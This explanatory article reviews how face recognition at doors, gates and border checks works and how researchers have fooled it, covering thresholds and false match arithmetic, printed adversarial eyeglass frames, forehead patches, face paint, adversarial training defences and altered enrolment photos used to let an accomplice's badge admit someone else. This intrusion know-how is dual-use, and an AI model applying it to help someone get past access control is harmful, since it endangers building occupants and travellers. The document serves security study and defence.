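# Adversarial attacks on face and badge checks at doors and gates

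## How a camera decides who may enter

Face recognition at a door is a form of access control. A camera photographs the person who wants to come in, software compares the picture with a photograph the building's operator already holds, and the lock opens or stays shut. Offices, airports and border posts use these checks alongside or instead of badges and guards. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, trace the idea to the 1960s and the first successful system to the early 1990s. The big improvement came in 2014, when DeepFace, a neural network trained on 4 million face images, matched people fairly well on a standard set of photographs from the web.

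Someone can make networks of this kind misjudge a picture by deliberately altering it, sometimes in ways an onlooker would never notice. Older tricks, such as using borrowed or forged badges, still exist too, and a camera handles some of them better than others. Following a single entry through the system helps show which.

### From the badge to the open gate

Suppose an employee holds a badge numbered 1147 to the reader at a lobby gate, thereby claiming to be employee 1147. The system fetches the reference photo for that employee. The operator took or received this photo at enrolment, the step that tied it to the employee's identity, and may store it in a database or on the badge itself. The camera then takes the live image, a picture of whoever is standing at the gate.

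This step sometimes fails for ordinary reasons. In June 2019, staff from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, watched passengers board aircraft using face recognition. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) reports that some cameras did not trigger, and others triggered only after the passenger had moved away and come back.

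Once there is a picture, a detector finds the face in it, and an alignment step rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known network from 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026). That removes about two thirds of the errors.

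The aligned face goes to the face matcher, the software that scores how likely two face images are to show the same person. The matcher does not compare pixels. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred), and compares the lists. What makes the numbers useful is the training. FaceNet's developers trained it on triplets of images, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted the network until the two embeddings of the same person lay closer together than either lay to the stranger's. Later networks such as ArcFace do much the same with angles, pushing different people's embeddings apart in direction. A common way to score two embeddings *a* and *b* is therefore the cosine of the angle between them:

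similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The resulting score is 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The matcher accepts two images as the same person if the score is above a threshold. The gate then opens if employee 1147 has permission for this door.

The raw score means very little unless you know how often strangers reach it. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by the scientist who administers NIST's tests, gives several algorithms' scores for two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored the pair at 0.4118, a strong match, and a 2014 algorithm scored it at 0.562, a failure. Another recent algorithm, which uses a different scale, gave 6803.72.

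### Two error rates and one threshold

A matcher's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own photo that it wrongly rejects.

The threshold affects how often the camera admits strangers and how often it refuses employees. Suppose employees' live images mostly score between 0.5 and 0.9 against their own reference photos, with a few at 0.4 because of poor light or a turned head, while strangers mostly score below 0.3, with a rare one at 0.45. A threshold of 0.35 admits every employee and the rare stranger. Raising it to 0.5 keeps that stranger out, but also the badly photographed employees. As long as the two groups of scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, though a better matcher has less overlap. This is why Grother holds that no single percentage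 can state a matcher's accuracy, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), and why testers fix one error rate and measure the other.

The system's owner chooses the threshold, and Grother treats that choice as a matter of policy. How often a strict threshold wrongly rejects legitimate people depends heavily on the pictures. The figures below are NIST's, as the vendor Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarised them in October 2026. The median covers all developers with a result in that test.

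| Images compared | False match rate held at | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots with each other | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photos with border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border photos with each other | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photos with kiosk photos | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The kiosk row probably comes closest to the conditions at an unattended door. The people photographed were cooperating, but no operator was there to tell them where to stand, and many of the pictures show the head tilted down or partly out of frame. At the best mugshot figure, a building where 2,000 people come in each morning would wrongly reject 4 people a day. It would wrongly reject 67 at the best kiosk figure and 263 at the median kiosk figure.

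An owner with 263 annoyed employees in the lobby would probably lower the threshold. People who are wrongly rejected complain, whereas a wrongly admitted stranger usually goes unreported, so most of the pressure is to make the check more lenient. Grother and colleagues call calibration of the threshold imprecise, because the rate of false matches at a given threshold changes with image quality and with who is in the pictures. Owners start from the vendor's recommendation and refine it with tests or logs.

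### One comparison or two thousand

The gate with the badge reader makes a one-to-one check, comparing the live face with the photo of the person the badge belongs to. Some doors don't use badges and make a one-to-many check instead. The matcher compares the live image with every enrolled person's reference photo and admits the person if the best score clears the threshold.

Take a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and 2,000 enrolled people. A stranger who picks up a lost badge and tries it at the one-to-one gate faces a single comparison and gets through 1 time in 10,000. At the badgeless door the same stranger faces 2,000 comparisons and needs only one of them to go wrong. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is

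1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. The matcher is the same in both cases, and so is the threshold. To bring the stranger's chance at the badgeless door back down to 1 in 10,000, the owner would need a false match rate of about 1 in 20 million per comparison. The vendor ROC made a related point in a talk at NIST's 2025 conference, arguing that one-to-one tests ought to start reporting results at 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, although measuring such rare events takes a great deal of data.

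Good algorithms can meet such demands, but they then turn away some people who should be let in. Grother and colleagues simulated 567 flights of 420 passengers each, with a threshold at which only 1 in 3,333 people not booked on the flight would match anybody on it. If comparisons are independent, that is roughly 1 in 1.4 million per comparison. With one stored photo per passenger, the best algorithm failed to recognise 0.13% of the real passengers. When the researchers enrolled 42,000 people, as at a central airport checkpoint, and kept the 1 in 3,333 rate, the lowest failure rate was 0.43%, about three times as high with a list a hundred times as long. Storing several photos per traveller reduced errors considerably.

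The independence assumption is doubtful because some pairs of strangers are more likely to match than others. Identical twins score almost as high as two images of the same person. Very small images and turned heads also increase false matches, and the rate varies with where people were born. Grother reports results for one matcher on men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold meant to give about 1 false match in 33,000. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana.

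Because of this, the 18% chance of a false match in the 2,000-person building varies widely from one stranger to another. A stranger who falsely matches enrolled people at a rate of 1 in 100,000 comparisons has a 2% chance of matching someone, while at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance is 86%. The 18% is useful as a warning that the risk grows with the number of comparisons, but it is a poor prediction for any particular person at the door.

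A one-to-many check can be harder to cheat than a one-to-one check when the impostor has to match a particular person. Grother and colleagues consider a visitor who wants to overstay a visa and sends a confederate to the airport so that the visitor is recorded as having left. The confederate presents no badge or boarding pass to claim the visitor's identity, so the search has to return the visitor and nobody else on the list, which is unlikely unless the two look very much alike. Someone who only wants to get inside a building doesn't have this difficulty, since a match with any enrolled person will do.

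### Whether the badge is genuine, the face matches and a face is there

A gate with a badge reader and a camera has to check three separate things: whether the badge is genuine, meaning that the operator issued it and nobody has changed it since; whether the live face matches the reference photo; and whether there is a real face in front of the camera.

The matcher only judges whether the live face and the reference photo show the same person, so it can be correct and still let the wrong person in. If a forger makes a badge with their own photograph, and the gate takes its reference photo from the badge, both images show the forger, and even a perfect matcher will give them a high score. If an intruder holds up a picture of an employee, both images show the employee, so the match is again correct. Catching the forger requires authenticating the badge, for example through a chip with signed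 data. Catching the intruder requires presentation attack detection, also known as liveness detection, which uses software or sensors to judge whether the camera sees a real, present face.

Grother and colleagues attribute successful mask attacks to missing or poor attack detection, and say they are "not the fault of the recognition algorithm per-se". NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes separate branches of testing, one for recognising who is in an image and another for analysing the image itself, which includes attack detection. A buyer therefore can't tell from a good rank in the recognition tests whether a product can spot a printed photograph.

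Each added check also turns away some honest people. If the matcher wrongly rejects 1% of employees and the liveness check wrongly flags another 2%, close to 3% will have to wait for a guard. This is one reason owners sometimes leave the liveness check off or set it loosely, and you can't tell from a product brochure whether they have done so.

### What attackers want, know and can alter

An attacker at a face check tries either to be accepted as a particular other person (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised as themselves (dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation). Getting through a locked door requires impersonation, because the system rejects a face that matches nobody. Dodging matters where the camera is used to keep out particular people, such as a dismissed employee or a gambler on a casino's exclusion list. Vakhshiteh and colleagues note that dodging is easier, because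 any wrong result is enough. The badgeless door falls between the two in difficulty, since the intruder must be mistaken for someone else, but any of 2,000 people will do.

The crudest means is a presentation attack, which is showing the camera something other than one's own unaltered face, such as a print, a screen or a mask. An adversarial example is subtler. It is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misjudges it, often in a way people do not notice. Researchers usually write the search for one as an optimisation problem. For impersonation, with *x* the attacker's image, *r* the victim's reference photo, *s* the matcher's score and *T* the threshold, the problem is to find the altered image *x*′ that

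minimises ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ subject to *s*(*x*′, *r*) ≥ *T*

This is the smallest change that moves the score past the threshold *T*. For dodging, *r* is the attacker's own stored photo, and the score must fall below *T*.

A small change to an image can be enough because the embedding depends on every pixel, and many tiny changes that all push the score the same way can add up to a large shift. A person sees only faint noise. Training teaches the network to tell people apart in photographs like those it was trained on, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so for images deliberately made to fall outside that range. Unintended flaws in an image can also raise the score. Grother shows two different people getting a high score because one of the images was only 32 by 24 pixels, and advises keeping anomalous inputs away from the network.

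How well an attacker can fool the model depends on what they know about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals. Kilany and Mahfouz think white-box conditions are rare in practice, since companies seldom publish their parameters. But an attacker without the parameters can still work on a substitute model, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to mislead one network also misleads another that learned the same task. How often this works against a given product has to be measured, even if the product's internals are secret.

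The defences that Kilany and Mahfouz survey either change the model or screen or clean its input. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data, which helps against the kinds of attack the developers included but leaves the model open to others. Other defences try to detect altered images or remove the alteration before matching.

At an actual gate, an attacker has three things to work on.

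- The live face. Glasses, make-up, a mask or a picture held up to the lens all change what the camera sees.
- The reference photo. If people submit their own pictures at enrolment, someone can submit an altered one, or a morph, a single face image blended from two people so that it matches both.
- The badge. It can be stolen, copied or forged, or carry a photo that somebody has replaced.

Which attacks are feasible depends on how the system gets its images. Vakhshiteh and colleagues distinguish physical attacks, which change the face before the camera captures it, from digital ones, which change the captured image. Faint noise spread over every pixel is a digital attack, and a person standing in front of a fixed lobby camera cannot apply it unless they can tamper with the camera's feed. Anything they wear to fool the camera has to work at different distances, in different lighting and as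 their head moves, without looking strange to a guard. An attacker who submits an enrolment photo faces none of these limits, because they control the whole file and can take as long as they need. An operator can prevent most attacks of this kind by taking every reference photo on its own premises.

### Accuracy among people who are not trying to cheat

Face matchers have become very good. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million photos of other people, then searched for it with other pictures of himself, using ten current algorithms. The pictures that returned his portrait in first place with a high score included one with his head turned 90 degrees. A good matcher does not by itself show that a door is hard to fool.

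False match rates usually describe two people drawn at random, as Grother and colleagues point out, or at random within the same age, sex and race. Neither is trying to look like the other, whereas an attacker can choose whom to impersonate. The one-to-one gate's false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is about right for an intruder who finds a badge at random. But by the same arithmetic as at the badgeless door, there is an 18% chance that the matcher would confuse the intruder with at least one of the 2,000 employees. An intruder who could identify that employee and get hold of their badge would no longer face odds of 1 in 10,000, even without altering anything. Identifying the employee may be hard, but the published rate does not measure how hard.

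Deliberately altering what the camera sees takes an attacker further from the test conditions. Kilany and Mahfouz's survey of ways to mislead face recognition networks reports that accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used set of web photographs, has passed 99.8%, but that set includes no one who is trying to mislead them. Faces are also not secret. Grother rates a digital copy of someone's face as easy to obtain, from social media or a company's website, and a copy of their fingerprint or iris as difficult.

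An attacker can also do worse than the published rate, because a clumsy mask may set off the liveness check where a bare face would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted. An owner needs to know the share of attackers who both get past the attack detection and match the intended person. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines this as the impostor attack presentation match rate. To measure it, people must make masks and other artefacts in a controlled, repeatable way and try them on the same equipment. Grother and colleagues also suggest having a "red team" attack the working system.

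A gate's own records are poor evidence of how well it stops attacks, because attacks make up a tiny share of all attempts. A year of logs with no known intruder could mean that the gate stopped every attacker, that nobody tried, or that those who tried got in undetected. The matcher's logs also don't cover what happens after a rejection. In the visa case, Grother and colleagues expect that a confederate whom the camera turned away could appeal to the airline's staff, who would check the documents and face themselves and probably let the person board.

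## Printed eyeglass frames that change whom the camera recognises

Most early work on misleading neural networks altered the image file itself, which a person standing in front of a lobby camera cannot do. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues instead printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames and wore the glasses to make face recognition networks misidentify them as other people. They chose glasses because people commonly wear them, so a bystander would have little reason to be suspicious and the wearer could blame a wrong match on chance.

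### From faint noise to a pattern on the frames

Unlike the matcher at the lobby gate, which compares two embeddings, each network in this experiment chose from a fixed list of people it had learned in training. For an image *x*, the network returns *f*(*x*), a list with one probability for each person, and its answer is the person with the highest probability.

An attacker who wants to pass for person *t* needs a change *r* to the image that makes *t* the answer. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier written this search as finding the *r* that

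minimises |*f*(*x* + *r*) − *h*ₜ| + κ|*r*|

Here *h*ₜ is the output the attacker wants, with probability 1 for *t* and 0 for everyone else. The first term shrinks as the network's output approaches *h*ₜ. The second term is the size of the change, and κ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it small. In a white-box attack, the attacker repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the sum.

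Sharif and colleagues first ran such a search on image files, with changes allowed anywhere on the face. It succeeded every time against a network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, and it changed the average pixel on the face by only 1.7 units of colour value. But when they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9, more than ten times as large, so changes this faint would be lost in printing.

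The researchers confined the change to a pair of glasses covering about 6.5% of the image, but did not limit how much the colours there could change. In tests on image files, every attempt to dodge recognition still succeeded, as did 92% of impersonation attempts against the 2,622-person network.

On a real face the head turns, the glasses slip and the expression changes, so the researchers looked for a single pattern that worked across a whole set *X* of photographs of the wearer, and moved the frames about slightly during the search. Cameras also capture sharp jumps between neighbouring dots poorly, and such jumps look odd on glasses. To discourage them, the researchers added a penalty called total variation (*TV*), which sums the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. A third difficulty is that printers can't produce every colour a screen can. The non-printability score (*NPS*)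 rises as the pattern's colours get further from those the printer can make. The full problem was to find the *r* that

minimises Σ ℓ(*f*(*x* + *r*), *t*) + κ₁ *TV*(*r*) + κ₂ *NPS*(*r*), summing over all *x* in *X*

where ℓ is a loss that is low when the network gives person *t* a high probability, and κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of smoothness and printability. For dodging, the attackers put their own identity in place of *t* and make the loss as large as possible. Each extra demand leaves the search less freedom to mislead the network, which is why success in image files doesn't guarantee success on a face.

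### Three wearers and two lists of people

For the physical tests, the researchers trained two networks, both built on a published one that had scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. One was trained to recognise ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other was trained to recognise 140 celebrities and three of the researchers. Those three wore the glasses, and each tried to avoid being recognised by each network and to impersonate one randomly chosen person on it.

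Three people stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly while the camera took 30 to 50 pictures per session. When they weren't wearing the printed frames, both networks recognised all three in every picture.

Dodging worked in at least 80% of the pictures for every wearer, and in 97% or more in five of the six cases. In the sixth case, frames of the usual size had failed against the ten-person network in every picture. The wearer was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, and the researchers suspect that the network had come to associate glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised the success rate to 80% but were easier to notice.

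Impersonation was much less even. The last column counts only pictures in which the target's probability also cleared a threshold.

| Network | Wearer | Target | Pictures taken for the target | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | White man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | South Asian woman, 24 | A male colleague, 24 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
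| 143 people | White man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | South Asian woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

A 41-year-old man passed for Milla Jovovich far more easily than another man passed for Clive Owen, so how alike two people look to a human was a poor guide to whether the attack would work. The researchers guess that some targets are hard for some wearers to impersonate. They point out that a success rate of one in six could be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. That seems optimistic for these two pairs, since none of their pictures got through with the threshold in place.

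### How much of this carries over to a door

Six pairs of people are too few to estimate how often attackers in general would succeed. The thresholds were also lenient. At its threshold, the 143-person network wrongly accepted about 4 in 1,000 images, 40 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed for the lobby gate. When the researchers tried to bring false acceptances down to zero, the network accepted only 41% of genuine images, too few for a working door. A modern matcher can use a much stricter threshold without rejecting so many genuine images, and an impersonator would have to meet that threshold.

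A network that recognises only ten people has few possible wrong answers, which helps an attacker aiming at one of them, though two of the three wearers still succeeded in every picture with the longer list. The wearers were also on the lists, so the frames had to overcome the network's correct answer as well as produce a wrong one. An outsider at a real door usually isn't enrolled and wouldn't face that added difficulty.

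The attackers' knowledge matters more. They had the networks' parameters, which an intruder normally wouldn't. *FACESEC*, a 2021 paper by Tong, Chen and colleagues, measured how much this knowledge helps. They simulated adversarial glasses in image files and tried to avoid being recognised by networks that had learned 100 people, varying how much the attacker knew. An attacker who lacked some of the information had to build a substitute network and hope that a pattern made for it would also fool the real one.

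| Network | Attacker knows nothing | Knows the training photographs | Knows the architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace (largest version) | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

The glasses nearly always worked when the attacker knew everything about the recognition system, and mostly failed when the attacker knew nothing about it. Knowing the training photographs hardly helped, but knowing the network's design, or architecture, helped a great deal. The low success rates in the first column may not hold for an owner whose vendor builds on a well-known published design.

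Those networks, like the ones tested in 2016, picked a person from a fixed list. Door systems generally compare embeddings instead, and Tong and colleagues found that attackers with no knowledge of the system did much better against that method. Their simulated glasses dodged VGGFace 79% of the time when it compared embeddings, up from 23% when it used a fixed list. For FaceNet, the rate rose from 13% to 54%. The 2016 tests may therefore have understated the problem, at least for dodging, because they used fixed lists.

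Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on a commercial online service that they had trained to recognise the same ten people. They picked four pairs of attacker and target, and all the impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. They used only image files for this test, not printed glasses. The service returned its three best guesses with confidence scores, which let them check whether each new pattern was an improvement. A gate that only opens or stays shut gives an attacker much less information, and a guard would probably intervene long before the hundredth attempt.

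A liveness check may not help much against printed frames, because the face behind them is real and present. The 2016 tests included neither a liveness check nor a guard. The researchers say they tested a narrower range of lighting and distances than an attacker would meet in practice, though they think the conditions were reasonable for a door inside a building.

### Better-looking frames and the people who judged them

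In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) tested their 2016 method with more head movement. Three wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle in front of four networks. The method misled the networks in 67% of video frames when the goal was dodging and in 31% when it was impersonation. For the man who had needed larger glasses in 2016, dodging failed completely against three of the four networks. The high success rates of 2016 seem to have depended on people holding fairly still.

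The group's new method trains one network, the generator, to design frames, and a second, the discriminator, to tell those designs from pictures of real ones. Training adjusts the generator until its designs resemble real glasses and also mislead the face recognition network. The method learns what looks normal from thousands of examples because nobody knew how to write a rule for it. Wearers of the new glasses avoided recognition in 97% of video frames and impersonated the target in just under 70%. The glasses also kept working as the light changed from the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop.

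The 70% figure is somewhat inflated because when an impersonation failed, the researchers drew another random target, and in one case they needed four. Even among the pairs they kept, one worked in only 3% of video frames, and four of the twelve had no successes when a threshold was applied. An intruder can switch to an easier target at the badgeless door, where any enrolled person will do, but not when using a stolen badge.

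The 2016 paper had left open whether anyone would notice the glasses, so Sharif and colleagues tested this with 301 people in an online study. The researchers said they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns, showed each participant 15 real designs and 15 attack designs in random order, and asked which were real. Participants called the real designs real 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the new attack designs, 31% for the 2016 designs made for image files, and 34% for the 2016 designs made for printing. The most convincing 14% of the new printable designs were called real as often as the most convincing half of the real ones.

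This is decent evidence that the newer patterns look more like something a shop would sell, but little evidence about whether a guard would notice them. Participants saw only flat images of unworn frames, all the same shape. They also knew that some of the designs came from an algorithm and were looking for them, while a guard in a lobby has other things to do and sees each pair for a few seconds. That should make the glasses harder to catch than in the study. But a guard sees the printed frames on a face, where a badly fitted pattern might stand out, and the study can't show which effect is bigger.

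### Hats, foreheads and phone screens

Other researchers soon moved the pattern off the glasses. In 2019 Komkov and Petiushko put a printed sticker on a hat. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) notes that they kept the pattern within the sticker's rectangle. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, they attacked a public version of ArcFace, a much stronger network than those of 2016. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to keep faces from being recognised, traces this work through to make-up and patterned face masks, and to attacks that simulate the shape of the whole head and the lighting while searching for a pattern. Vakhshiteh and colleagues also describe a cap that shines infrared dots onto the wearer's face, an attack relevant to face readers with infrared cameras.

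Researchers have more recently tried to design attacks without knowledge of the target network. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey patch for the forehead using only similarity scores from a copy of ArcFace. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, which was not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

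The FaceNet result is probably less alarming than it looks. In tests on image files, the researchers also pasted a piece of a stranger's forehead onto the face, without optimising it. On one dataset, this defeated FaceNet in 68% of cases, compared with 86% for the optimised patch. For ArcFace, the figures were 6% and 81%. Much of the patch's effect on FaceNet therefore came from covering the forehead with something that looked like skin, and optimising the patch helped mainly against ArcFace.

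Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera without knowing anything about its software. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths with a pattern on its screen. The better version of the pattern stopped the camera from identifying them correctly in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks shown in the same way. A blank screen or a random pattern had no such effect, so the phone wasn't simply hiding the face. The researchers told the manufacturer about the attack. The test was small, but it resembles a face check at an actual door more closely than the other experiments described here.

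In the largest and most reassuring of the recent tests, *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs in good light. Ten matchers averaged 99.5% accuracy without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best optimised pattern. With that optimised pattern, one version of FaceNet fell to 49%, while five of the ten matchers stayed above 90%. Before painting anyone, the researchers had used an image generator to simulate the same pattern on photographs, and average accuracy was 26%. A new attack tested only on image files may therefore be much less effective on real faces.

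All three recent experiments tested dodging, which doesn't open a locked door. Several of the painted participants reported that they could no longer unlock their phones, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use strict thresholds, so a smaller drop in the match score is enough to cause a rejection. A stricter threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder, so an owner who mainly wants to keep strangers out should still prefer it. The balance is different for a camera that looks for banned people, because they can get past it by dodging.

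Physical impersonation without knowledge of the matcher has been tested less on people, but it remains possible. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention an attack using printed three-dimensional pieces worn on the face, which can evade both recognition networks and checks for fake faces. They add that it requires special printing and a precise fit.

### Training the matcher on attacks

The most popular defence inside the matcher is adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to generate adversarial examples, added them to the training data, and reduced a network's errors on handwritten digits. In its modern form the method is a contest between two searches. The developer looks for the network parameters θ that solve

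min over θ of Σ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

where the sum runs over the training images *x* with their correct identities *y*. The inner part plays the attacker. Among all the changes δ in a permitted set Δ, it finds the one that makes the network's loss largest. The outer part is the developer's reply, adjusting the parameters so that even this worst change does as little harm as possible. In practice the two alternate: attack the current network, train it on the results, then attack it again. This makes training slower, as Kilany and Mahfouz note, because the developer has to keep generating new examples.

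The training doesn't protect against changes outside Δ, the set of changes it covers. Sharif and colleagues met a mild form of this problem while preparing their 2018 tests. Adding ordinary-looking frames to photographs, with no attempt to mislead, made their 143-person network misidentify the wearer 27% of the time. After they added pictures with such frames to the training data, the figure dropped below 5%. In tests on image files, the retrained network still failed every time to recognise wearers of frames designed to mislead it.

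Tong and colleagues examined a defence against wearable attacks. Its developers had trained networks on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles, hoping that this would also protect against glasses. With this training, VGGFace resisted more than 70% of attacks with glasses or stickers. But face masks printed with coloured grids succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five networks trained this way. On the fifth, FaceNet, the training cut the masks' success from 100% to 24% but did considerably less against glasses and stickers. It would have been hard to predict which attacks the training would stop on which network, so a vendor's claim that its matcher has had adversarial training means little unless the vendor also says which attacks it trained on and which it tested.

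### What hardening cost in the 2025 challenge

Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues organised a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that compared several defences against the same attacks (*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, 2025). The competition used only digital image files, and the teams received clean face images and versions altered by ten attack methods. The final test used four methods, three of them new to the teams, on a private set of good-quality photographs. The organisers designed the gradient-based attacks on a copy of ArcFace and relied on transfer, so the attacks were black-box.

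In one track, teams submitted matchers that were supposed to keep working under attack. The organisers scored them by

robustness = (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate)

with both rates measured under attack. For a matcher, the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects genuine pairs. A perfect matcher would score 1.

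| Main defence | Equal error rate on clean images | Attack success rate | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the image before matching | 4.11% | 30.84% | 0.51 |
| Cleaning the image with a restoration network | 12.90% | 35.44% | 0.42 |
| The same team's second version | 13.11% | 35.78% | 0.42 |
| Adversarial training | 39.24% | 52.50% | 0.24 |

The adversarially trained matcher came last by a wide margin. Its equal error rate was 39% on clean images, where random guessing would give 50%. Attacks based on calculated noise raised that rate only to between 40% and 41%. The training may have made the matcher resistant to these attacks, but it left the matcher too inaccurate to be of much use.

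Adversarial training is not the only possible cause of the gap between 4% and 39%. The teams used different networks, and the winner started from one already trained on a large face dataset. No one entered the same network with and without adversarial training, so the results don't show how much of the gap it caused. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on how a team implements the method and whether it fits the attacks in the test.

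Blurring won partly because it removes the fine detail that contains calculated noise. Against the blurred matcher, one noise method succeeded in only 6% of impersonations and another in 20%. Much cruder damage caused more errors. A grid of black lines across the face made the same matcher fail to recognise the right person in 71% of cases, and scrambling the most significant part of each pixel's value did so in 82%. Blurring would probably also be less effective against printed glasses, because their designers already make the pattern smooth enough for a camera to capture.

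None of these entries came close to the accuracy a door check needs. On clean images, the winner would wrongly admit 4.11% of strangers, or about one in 24, whereas NIST tests matchers on visa and border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. The challenge is useful for comparing defences, but its results don't show how a commercial matcher would behave under the same attacks.

In the other track, teams left the matcher unchanged and tried to detect altered images, with better results. The winning detector missed 0.19% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean ones. Another team's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% of the clean images but missed 8.73% of the altered ones, largely because it was poor at detecting the grid of black lines. In the building with 2,000 people arriving each morning, the winning detector would wrongly stop about 69 people and the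 other about 9.

These detectors faced attackers who didn't know about them, which makes detection easier. In 2018, Sharif and colleagues trained a detector that made no errors on a test set of altered and clean faces. They then searched for glasses designs that would mislead both the detector and the face recognition network. In tests on image files, dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded in at least 90% of attempts. The new designs were slightly easier for people to spot. Participants in the online study took them for real designs 43% of the time, compared with 49% for designs made to mislead only the face recognition network.

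## Enrolment photographs altered to mislead the matcher

Someone who submits their own enrolment photo can alter every pixel in it, so each change can be far smaller than with printed glasses. The glasses need strong colours partly because they cover so little of the face.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes work by pointing out that neural networks, despite their many layers, behave a lot like linear models. A linear model multiplies each pixel *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

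score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Take a photo with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and weights that average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then raises the score by 0.0001 on average, and together they raise it by

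10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

No pixel value changes by more than 3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because about half the changes would raise it and half would lower it. If the weights are all the same size, the noise typically has a net effect of about 0.01, a hundredth of the attack's effect. In a real network the weights differ from picture to picture, so the attacker makes many small changes and recalculates the weights each time.

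By the same arithmetic, a pattern confined to 6.5% of the picture, like the glasses, covers only 650 pixels, and each must change by about 0.15 to have the same effect. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) saw this in a real network when they confined the changes to half of a face picture, and then to a quarter. The noise needed to reach the same target became easy to see.

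### One photo for a person and a machine

Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, use "poisoning" to mean corrupting the stored pairing of a face with an identity, whereas Kilany and Mahfouz use it to mean tampering with a network's training data. Corrupting a reference photo changes only the image that the matcher compares with the live face, not the matcher itself. The crudest way is to get the attacker's photo stored under an accomplice's name. That should be hard, because the two people usually look different and whoever accepts the photo may notice.

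Chick (2020), in *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems*, describes an attempt at the security company McAfee to get round this difficulty. In the team's scenario, the attacker is on a no-fly list and the accomplice isn't. The accomplice applies for a passport with an altered photo, and the attacker then travels under the accomplice's name. The photo has to meet two conditions:

- A person who looks at it must take it for the accomplice.
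- The matcher must score it above the threshold against live images of the attacker.

At the lobby gate, the accomplice would be employee 1147, who uploads the altered photo and lends the attacker the badge.

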